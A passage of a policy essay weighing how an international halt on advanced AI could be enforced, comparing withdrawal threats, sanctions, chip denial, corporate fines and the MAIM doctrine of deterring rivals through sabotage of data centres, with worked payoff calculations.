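Between equal rivals, q is about 50 per cent even if the other side reacts immediately, so instant detection would not save the agreement in the last two rows. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, this is true whenever V exceeds about 2.2, near the bottom of the range that Aarne and Petrie give for a government that values resources in proportion.

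A high enough risk of catastrophe would deter even a government that was certain to win the race if it survived. By the inequality above, r would have to exceed 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V is 1.5 and a half when V is 2. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from their inequality. With V at 10 and r at 20 per cent, their formula implies that the agreement is safe, but a government certain to win if it survived would expect 8 from defecting and 1 from complying.

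### When the defector is far ahead

The threat of withdrawal deters less as the violator's lead grows. With V at 1.5 and r at 10 per cent, a violator caught immediately can expect 0.675 from the resumed race, about a third less than the agreement was worth to it. If it has raised its chance of winning to 74 per cent before anyone notices, it loses nothing. At 90 per cent it can expect 1.215, more than it would have had by complying, while the complying state can expect 0.135. Threatening to resume the race would not deter a government that expected to get that far.

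Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes defection look less attractive than it is. Most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 68 per cent. A state with a large lead could also use some of it to improve safety, which would lower r and make defection even more tempting.

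The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to join. In the original example, a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would turn down an agreement worth 1. It might join if the state that is behind offered concessions, or if the leading state came to think the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare agreements that rely only on verification with agreements under which chips block forbidden computations. With verification alone, a state can break the rules at once, but its rival can respond just as quickly, which keeps q close to 50 per cent. Rules built into chips are harder to break, but if one state secretly found a way around them, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and q could rise well above 50 per cent.

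Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. But both sides would keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, and could turn them all to forbidden work on the day the agreement collapsed. That would make the resumed race more dangerous, though the prospect might also discourage both sides from restarting it. Aarne and Petrie would prefer built-in rules if a state could win a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the agreement, but in 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible.

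### Why withdrawal suits small breaches badly

Aarne and Petrie assume that the agreement collapses when either side detects any defection. They recognise that real violations would range from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, and that how such violations are handled may strongly affect whether an agreement lasts.

Suppose one state's secret research raises its chance of winning a resumed race from 50 to 52 per cent. If the other state withdraws, it gives up an agreement worth 1 for a race worth about 0.65. It would do better to complain and keep the agreement, and the violator knows this. The violator could therefore repeat the breach, adding two points each time. After twelve breaches its chance of winning would be 74 per cent, and after the thirteenth it would gain by racing openly. The race would then be worth only about 0.32 to the other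 state. The complying state therefore has good reason not to withdraw early on, and by the time it does have reason to, the threat of withdrawal no longer deters the violator.

A temporary withdrawal would do less harm. Downs and colleagues model one for trade agreements, in which a state answers even a modest violation by raising its own tariffs for a fixed period. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of never cooperating again, which game theorists call the "grim strategy", can support a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

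Researchers would keep what they learned while an AI halt was suspended, so a suspension could not be reversed the way a tariff can after a trade dispute. Each suspension would bring both sides closer to the systems they had agreed not to build. Aarne and Petrie suggest avoiding this problem by having the violator accept more intrusive inspections for a time to win back trust. This could work while the violator's lead is still moderate and both sides want the agreement to survive. It would be harder if the other side had discovered a secret data centre, since it would wonder how many more there were.

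### Managing breaches or punishing them

Many scholars of international law do not think a small breach calls for punishment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states usually fail to comply because the rules are ambiguous, the government lacks the means to carry them out, or social and economic conditions have changed, rather than because they decided to cheat. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so states seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes would require an "acceptable" level of overall compliance with a treaty rather than strict compliance.

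They adopt the working assumption that states generally keep their agreements. They do not claim to have proved this, and doubt that anyone could, but they give several reasons why it is plausible. Governments have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so officials normally follow the established rule. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, often over many years, and feel an obligation to keep them.

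This approach has obvious advantages when a laboratory miscounts its training operations. Inspectors could help it count correctly, and the parties could clarify an ambiguous rule, without anyone threatening to restart the race. Patience is riskier when breaches accumulate, and Chayes and Chayes do not expect it in every case. They write that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have reacted with hostility across the board, and the two countries might have been unable to cooperate for a long time. Their approach therefore also includes a threat of withdrawal, at least for serious violations.

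Downs and colleagues object that states comply easily with treaties that require little of them. To illustrate, they imagine someone who judges the effect of cuts in school music budgets by counting the orchestras' mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may play no more wrong notes than before, because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect states to violate.

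Cold War arms control offers some support for the claim that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, and the second left room for the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Where states accepted steadily deeper commitments, as in world trade and European integration, they strengthened enforcement too. But the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent without enforcement provisions, although Downs and colleagues doubt that it was as demanding as it looks, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. They also point to deliberate cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, when Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than it had announced.

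Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A halt to advanced AI would be very deep, but if states face a trust dilemma, its depth alone would not tempt them to break it. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if prisoner's dilemmas mattered much less in international regulation than game theorists assume.

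Whether further penalties are needed then depends on what governments believe about winning. In Aarne and Petrie's model, prompt detection and the prospect of a resumed race are almost enough to keep a government in the agreement if it puts V at 1.5. If it puts V at 3, sees a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and expects a 75 per cent chance of winning, it values defection at about 2.03. To deter it, other states would have to add an expected penalty of more than 1.02, slightly more than the agreement is worth to it.

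## The view that economic penalties should do the work

Other states would probably turn first to trade and finance for that additional penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name severe economic sanctions as the baseline, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted puts diplomacy and sanctions ahead of sabotage and force. Governments have long experience with sanctions, can tighten them gradually, and can lift them if a suspicion proves wrong. Sanctions are less likely to start a war than an attack on a data centre is, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the risk of military escalation a serious drawback of deterrence by sabotage. They add that if breaking the rules costs more than following them, careful developers gain a competitive advantage over reckless ones.

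It is less clear that sanctions could be large enough. Suppose a government values a decisive strategic advantage as highly as ten years of national income, and an embargo would cost it 2 per cent of its income each year for ten years, or a fifth of one year's income in total. Even if the embargo were certain, the government would gain from any breach that raised its chance of winning that advantage by more than two percentage points. An embargo five times as costly would raise that threshold only to ten points.

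The timing makes this worse, because the violator's losses from an embargo build up gradually, while the prize may come soon. A government that expected to win within six months, and to be unaffected by the embargo after that, would expect to lose only 1 per cent of a year's income.

### What each tool changes

Ordinary sanctions on trade and finance raise F, the size of the penalty, but do not directly limit the breach. A government that cares enough about its AI programme can protect the programme's budget and let the rest of the economy absorb the loss.

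Denying a violator chips and chip-making equipment also lowers g, the gain from the breach, because the violator has less computing power. MIRI explains why this could be effective. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the specialised memory these chips use. China is trying to reproduce each step, but progress is slow. Chips also wear out, so a country that cannot buy new ones gradually loses those it has.

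Denying a state new AI chips weakens it gradually, so it works well against a slow build-up but badly against a quick breakout by a state that already has the hardware. Suppose a state owns a million chips, loses a fifth of them each year, and would otherwise have doubled its stock annually. After three years of denial, it has 512,000 chips instead of eight million. After 26 weeks, the breakout time in the earlier example, it still has almost 900,000.

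Proposals for chip controls often combine prevention with punishment. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to the computing power needed for dangerous training runs. Export controls and production quotas would limit the supply of chips, sellers would check their customers, and a global registry would record where the chips go. When these controls fail, regulators would seize illicit chips and fine data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two stages to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and tax agencies later recover from anyone who has underpaid. The fines fall on data centre operators, so they depend on a government willing to collect them.

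A deposit would address a different problem, the reluctance of other states to punish a violator. Each party would place assets with a neutral custodian and forfeit them if the parties found it in breach. Nobody would have to give up trade to impose the penalty, and the violator could not refuse to pay. But the deposit would have to be large enough to deter a breach. In the earlier example, that means more than 125 for a breach that adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. A party that complies could also lose its deposit to a false alarm. If f is the chance of a false alarm, F is the deposit and B is what the agreement is worth to the party, joining makes sense only if B exceeds fF. With f at 5 per cent and a deposit of 125, an honest party would lose 6.25 on average. The largest deposits would have to come from the states most likely to win a race, which have the most bargaining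 power to refuse.

Withdrawing benefits after a breach requires no custodian and is usually easier than organising a punishment. MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications, along with technical assistance and help with costs for poorer countries. If membership is worth 0.3 a year to a state and it would lose ten years of benefits by cheating, F is 3. However, the states best placed to break out have large clusters of their own and would miss the benefits least.

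### A coalition of middle powers

Most of these tools depend on a coalition that includes both the United States and China, or that one of them leads. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have designed an agreement that would start without either country. It relies on middle powers, countries with some economic weight but little chance of building superintelligence first.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, explains why such countries might want this. A middle power cannot compete in the race, and acting alone it cannot make a superpower stop. It can ally itself with one superpower and hope for the best, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This strategy succeeds only if the patron wins, keeps control of its systems and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the patron ignores its sovereignty.

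The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Conjecture and ControlAI chose this threshold so that the coalition could exert real pressure from the start, and so that no country would have to antagonise a superpower before enough others had committed. Members would accept a system of inspections and limits, which could be taken from the middle sections of the MIRI treaty, and would then try to bring in everyone else.

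To put pressure on outsiders, members would first stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to them and restrict imports of their AI services. The import restrictions would deprive foreign developers of customers and protect members' companies from competitors that save money by ignoring safety rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are precedents for treating outsiders less favourably.

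The penalties would become heavier if an outsider went on to more dangerous research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic relations. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers each penalty. All members would act together, so the target would know what to expect and could not easily retaliate against one country at a time. The agreement would also recognise a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

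Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to keep growing because each new member makes it more expensive to stay outside. This can work, but growth can also stall. Suppose three outside countries would join once members accounted for 20, 30 and 45 per cent of world trade respectively. A coalition with 20 per cent attracts the first country, whose 12 per cent share brings the total to 32. That attracts the second, whose 10 per cent share brings the total to 42. The third country stays out, and if it is a superpower, the AI race continues.

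Supporters of this view hope that rivalry between the superpowers would then encourage them to join. If China joined, the United States would face an embargo by China as well as by the middle powers, and vice versa. Each could therefore do the other great damage by joining first. But a superpower would have to believe that a rival under embargo would give in before winning the AI race.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposal for being honest about what success would take, but considers it impossible to sell. He thinks it commits middle powers to a strategy with no way out and "great rewards for defection". A country that quietly kept trading with the United States would gain business from every partner that stopped. He accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economically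 suicidal.

Superpowers can use the same tools, probably to greater effect. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a US export-control directive of June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. American rules also cover some chip-making equipment that other countries produce with US technology. A middle power that joined an embargo could lose access to the best AI systems within days, while its own restrictions might take months to have an effect. Members could share such losses, and heavy penalties for leaving might keep the coalition together, but the coalition would then have to enforce its rules against its own members too.

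Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that the plan depends on starting early. While superintelligence looks distant, a superpower has little reason to endure a trade war to pursue it. Once its leaders think they are close to building it, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete economic isolation may not stop them.

### What the record of sanctions shows

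Researchers have collected a lot of evidence on whether sanctions work, but none of it concerns a prize of this size. The Global Sanctions Data Base covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023 and records the type of sanction, the political objective and the degree of success for each. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which relies on this research, sanctions achieve their policy goals about 30 per cent of the time. EXEL Magazine gives the research team's figure as 30 to 50 per cent. The paper that introduced the data, *The global sanctions data base*, found that the success rate rose until 1995 and has fallen since.

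These rates are a poor guide to how an AI agreement would fare. Sanctions increasingly aim to promote democracy and human rights, and a government may resist such demands because giving in would threaten its hold on power. Giving up a secret training run could be much easier. But a government might resist harder if it thought that holding out would let it dominate the world, and few of the governments in the data thought so.

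The economic damage is also smaller than the word "severe" suggests. *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4* used trade figures up to 2023 to estimate how far sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them. It compared actual trade with the predictions of a gravity model, a standard method of estimating trade from factors such as the size of two economies and the distance between them. On average the reduction was statistically significant but relatively small, and it varied widely. Many rich countries supported these sanctions, so they are one of the better tests of what a large coalition can do to a large economy.

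Poor coordination may explain part of the weakness of sanctions. Sabatini and Isard (2025) find that sanctioning governments cooperate better than before, but that gaps remain, including with the private companies that have to carry out the sanctions. They recommend regular reviews, fewer and clearer objectives, and a way to measure success. An AI agreement could at least make the objective clear, since "shut down this cluster and admit inspectors" is easier to check than most demands that governments attach to sanctions.

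### Threats that never become sanctions

The database excludes threats, which seriously limits its use for studying deterrence. If a threat works, nobody imposes the sanction and the case never enters the data. Political scientists who examined both threats and sanctions found that a significant number of coercion attempts ended at the threat stage, and that these produced significantly larger concessions than attempts in which sanctions followed.

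Studies of imposed sanctions are subject to a selection effect, because the governments that incur sanctions differ systematically from those that the threat deterred. Suppose 50 governments consider building nuclear weapons. The prospect of sanctions deters 40, and the other ten go ahead because they have little trade to lose. Sanctions then stop two of the ten. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 20 per cent, yet 42 of the 50 governments end up without a weapons programme.

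Sanctions should not be credited with all 42. If 25 of the governments would have decided against nuclear weapons anyway, the threat and the sanctions together changed the behaviour of 17 of the remaining 25, or 68 per cent, which is still more than three times the visible rate. Selection can also exaggerate success, since governments may prefer to threaten countries they expect to yield.

In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions over nuclear weapons programmes credible by writing it into law. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have since deterred countries from starting programmes but failed to stop those already under way. He combined a statistical analysis of which countries sought nuclear weapons with a dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's *Nicholas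 Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

Dependence on the United States seems to explain much of the difference. Countries that relied heavily on American trade and protection were more likely to abstain, while those that went ahead tended to be isolated already and so had less to lose. In a roundtable from the scholarly forum ISSF, reviewers of Miller's later book largely accepted his argument that sanctions are important. But few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and other things changed in the same decades, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

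For AI, this evidence is most encouraging about countries that have yet to start a programme. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. If those two agreed on a halt, a credible threat of sanctions might keep nearly every other country from starting. The evidence is much less relevant to the United States and China. Neither depends on a protector, and both would enter the agreement with experienced researchers and enormous numbers of chips. If either secretly resumed work, it would resemble the states with existing programmes, against which sanctions have failed.

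### Rewards compared with punishments

The threat that worked best against nuclear proliferation was partly the loss of American support, so an agreement might benefit from offering more rewards. Han, Pereira and colleagues have compared rewards with punishments in evolutionary models, in which developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has brought others the highest payoff. In their first model, from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), developers compete for a prize and choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is s times as fast, but it may cause a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

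When the prize is large and close, everyone does better with safe work if the probability of disaster exceeds

1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour has the advantage in spreading through the population, however, only if that probability exceeds

1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two values are 33 and 78 per cent. Between those values, developers tend to race even though they would all gain from being careful.

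In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han and colleagues model developers who can punish or reward one another. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe one, though this also slows its own work, or it can help another safe developer go faster. Punishment makes unsafe work less attractive, but when the risk of disaster is low, it can also suppress worthwhile innovation. In several scenarios, rewards encourage safety without this drawback.

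The result does not transfer easily to a halt, because helping careful developers go faster makes sense if the aim is a safe race but defeats the purpose of a halt. States would have to reward compliance with something else, such as money or access to existing AI systems. The punishment in the model slows the violator, so it is more like denying chips than imposing a fine or an embargo. Rewards would also cost more over a long agreement, because members must pay them every year to everyone who complies, whereas a threat that works costs little beyond what is needed to keep it credible.

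### Fines on companies

Companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a government that wants to keep an agreement could also penalise its own developers. One example of an ordinary regulatory penalty is in the European Union's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is the 3 per cent, which equals about eleven days' turnover.

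Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it expects to gain €600 million by skipping required safety work and releasing a model early, the maximum fine deters it as long as the chance of detection and punishment is above one half. If it expects to gain €5 billion, the fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. It helps that the maximum fine rises with the company's revenue, but the fine is based on last year's revenue, while the temptation depends on what the company hopes to earn in future. For a young company in a fast-growing market, the two amounts can differ greatly.

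The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the European market. If a fifth of the company's sales were in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it €8 billion in revenue, far more than the fine. Leicht doubts that the EU would use such powers against a leading American developer, because the company could appeal to the US government for help. In any case, the Act sets conditions for selling models in Europe, including extra duties for the most powerful ones, but does not prohibit large training runs.

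The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed in September 2026, contains no fines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States makes with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they undertake to meet regularly and develop standards.

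Audits could reveal breaches, but no formal penalty would follow. A company that broke its commitments might still lose customers or prompt Congress to pass a law. But Homeland Security News Wire observes that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities.

Larger fines could make such commitments effective within one country. They would help between countries only as long as each government wanted its own companies to comply, because a government that had decided to race could waive the fine or pay it for the company.

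## The view that sabotage or force must stand behind an agreement

A government that has decided to race can waive its companies' fines and endure an embargo, but it cannot train a model in a data centre that a rival has wrecked. Supporters of sabotage or military threats therefore argue that destroying the project denies the violator what it hoped to gain, and that a rival can do this before the violator is strong enough to resist.

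Suppose again that a government values a decisive strategic advantage at 1,000 and thinks a secret project has an even chance of winning it. Its expected gain is 500. If an embargo were sure to follow and did 50 worth of harm, the expected gain would fall to 450. If rivals instead had a nine in ten chance of destroying the project, it would fall to 50. If the government valued the advantage at 10,000, the same embargo would remove only 1 per cent of the expected gain, while the threat of destruction would still remove 90 per cent.

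### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage its rivals' most dangerous projects, so none could count on finishing one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They also expect states to renege on treaties that have no threat of force behind them.

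The trigger is a project that a rival regards as an imminent threat to its survival. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single it out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* because research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and because the state running it might lose control of the result if people barely supervise the work.

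The response would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI could follow. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states already have the means. Leading data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take so much time and money that its owner would fall behind.

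For the standoff to be stable, governments would have to explain in advance how they would escalate and which national interests they were defending. They would also need continuing talks about red lines, meaning the activities that would provoke an attack, and a way to inspect one another's projects. Finally, they would have to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage, since a rival could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.

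The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but MAIM depends on acting first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why. In its nuclear comparison, π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is a fixed cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

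(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 122 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, or 9,100 when it is 10 per cent. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore protect the peace by making a strike less likely to succeed. The model has no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because the winner dominates its rival completely, and if the winner loses control of its system, both are ruined. The threat must therefore target the project before it is finished.

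### Force with and without an agreement

MAIM in its simplest form needs no treaty. Each state watches its rivals, decides for itself what it will not tolerate, and acts when it sees fit. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would lead to a treaty, because states that can already disrupt one another's projects have a reason to accept inspections, and their ability to disrupt a forbidden project would make the treaty enforceable.

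The article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that Katzke and Futerman cited called for airstrikes to enforce an international moratorium on frontier AI, even against a country that had not signed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, points out that this assumes other states can observe progress towards dangerous AI, and that stopping it at some observable stage would prevent systems smarter than humans. Force against a non-signatory also raises a problem of legitimacy, because that country never accepted the limit.

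A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would combine MAIM with an international body. The body would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities and oversee development there. It could cut a violator off from the chips and models it controls. Member states could also intervene, through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. Sharing this power is meant to stop either the body or a single state from using the system to dominate everyone else.

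| Arrangement | What would justify force | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM without a treaty | A project that a rival sees as an imminent threat | Each rival for itself |
| Yudkowsky's moratorium | A data centre that defies the moratorium | The signatories |
| The treaty by Scher and colleagues | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence | Any party, with a review afterwards |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Dangerous development outside the shared system | The international body, or a state alone in extreme cases |

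An agreement can therefore settle what is forbidden before anyone attacks, whereas MAIM alone leaves that to each government's judgement. Governments may still disagree about the facts, and in two of the three arrangements that include an agreement, a single state could use force without waiting for the others.

### Where to draw the line

MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Nobody must be able to take the unwanted step without crossing the red line. The state making the threat must be able to explain the line clearly and see when someone crosses it, and it must be able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened loss must exceed the gain, and the target must respond to losses and gains.

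MIRI finds that MAIM fails the conditions about red lines most clearly. If the line is the deployment of fully automated researchers, rivals may have very little time to react once a state crosses it. An earlier line is hard to draw, because a model built to write software better will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge these capabilities from a distance.

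Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, yet it needs that threat to obtain inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought down the power grid to test exactly where that line is.

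Ambiguity probably discourages extreme acts, but the example is less helpful for gradual ones. A nationwide blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, whereas AI research can become a little more automated each month, with no single month in which a rival could say that the line had been crossed.

MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can observe these activities more easily, and a violator would still be far from dominance. But the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the activity provoking an attack would look much less dangerous.

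### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage removes the gain only if it works. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a state could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers who discover interference in a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen by 2025, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

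War games are weak evidence about what real attacks could do, but a simple calculation shows why it matters if sabotage succeeds only some of the time. Suppose a secret project costs 50, which its owner loses whether or not the project is destroyed. If the owner expects to gain 500 without sabotage, the project is still worth starting unless rivals have more than a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. If the owner values the prize at 10,000, rivals need more than a 99 per cent chance. The same chance of sabotage reduces the expected value of any prize by the same proportion, but what remains of a very large prize can still justify the attempt.

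Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whose 2025 commentary Hendrycks and Khoja quote, identify a related weakness. If a state would lose about as much by stopping its programme as by having it destroyed in an attack, it risks little more by defying the threat and has some chance of success. A threat limited to the project may therefore be too weak, so MIRI concludes that effective deterrence would need threats against other assets as well, which would carry a much greater risk of escalation.

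Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for the riskiest methods, the government has a reason to choose safer ones. It must also divert resources from research to defence. And if it hardens its sites while refusing inspections, its intentions become clearer, so others can justify a stronger response. These are real advantages, but slowing a violator down is not enough for an agreement if the violator can still finish first.

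Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks on data centres do not stop the progress in algorithms and hardware that will eventually make large sites unnecessary. Even with better weapons, deterrence could then delay dangerous AI but not prevent it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for little more than delay. They present MAIM as a way to hold back a race for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

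### The risk of escalation

Fear of retaliation could also deter the attacks that are supposed to deter a race. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States, in its 2018 nuclear posture review, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case they would not attack and the United States would have no reason to stop racing.

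Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments to protect important AI projects more heavily, possibly with large numbers of AI systems finding and fixing security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left, without the milder steps that were supposed to give both sides time to negotiate. A state might also strike a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there.

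Governments may well choose such defences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals its models. Such a commitment makes sense for a country protecting its industry, but it works against MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments that fear domination will consider sabotage or war whether or not anyone has drawn up a policy, and that agreed steps and better information would at least make mistakes less likely. More recent work supports the claim that the race itself creates danger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns, as Katzke and Futerman did, that fear of a rival's dominance may tempt states into preventive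 conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Threats of sabotage do not necessarily lower the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater danger of nuclear escalation, so they neither reject deterrence nor recommend it in most circumstances. The comparison also leaves out other options, such as an agreement that states keep for reasons other than the threat of sabotage, which might avoid both dangers.

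Some RAND researchers want to make attacks less tempting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a state expected to withstand a rival's lead in AI, it would have less reason to strike first. But Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so it would not enforce a halt.

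Governments may not behave as MAIM predicts. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent. If it did, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, but the calculation shows how quickly confidence falls when a policy depends on several uncertain reactions. Even if deterrence took hold, Delaney thinks it would need verification to last for years or decades, because each side would otherwise be under pressure to break out first.

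### Why small breaches would go unanswered

Force is most credible against an open bid for dominance and least credible against a small breach. Suppose that being dominated and going to war would each do 1,000 units of harm, and that attacking a data centre creates a 5 per cent chance of war. The expected harm to the attacker is therefore 50. If a project raises a rival's chance of dominance by 50 percentage points, a successful attack on it prevents an expected loss of 500. If a breach raises that chance by one point, the attack prevents an expected loss of only 10. A rival that can do the same calculation knows it can safely commit the smaller breach.

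Both MIRI and Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could exploit this by advancing in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. If an attack could undo everything the violator had gained, attacking would become worthwhile after the sixth one-point breach. But if half of each gain is knowledge, which no attack can remove, attacking would become worthwhile only after the eleventh breach, and the violator would keep five and a half points even if the attack succeeded completely.

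Setting the red line earlier makes this problem harder, because the first violations will be less dangerous. Few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over a training run slightly above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, even if the treaty required them to assume the worst about whoever ran it.

Delaney defends ambiguous threats with an analogy. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that nothing would happen. This is plausible, but Russian aircraft still enter NATO airspace. A vague threat of force can limit how far a state goes without stopping it from testing the boundary.

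A state could use the lower steps to answer smaller breaches. If covert sabotage carried only a 0.1 per cent chance of war, the attacker would lose 1 on average, so sabotage could be worth using against a one-point breach. But the violator might not learn anything from it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even when nobody can tell who was responsible, but also that early attacks can signal that a state has crossed a line. A malfunction that looks like an ordinary technical fault does not signal this. If the violator recognises the sabotage, it can retaliate against the complying state's permitted data centres, which are easy to find because the agreement requires their owner to declare them.

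Under multi-sovereign deterrence, the international body could restrict a violator's access to shared facilities instead of attacking. That would suit a small excess much better than a missile would. But it works only on chips that the body controls. If a government had a hidden cluster, the others would still have to decide whether the breach was worth a war.

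## The view that limits should be enforced by the chips themselves

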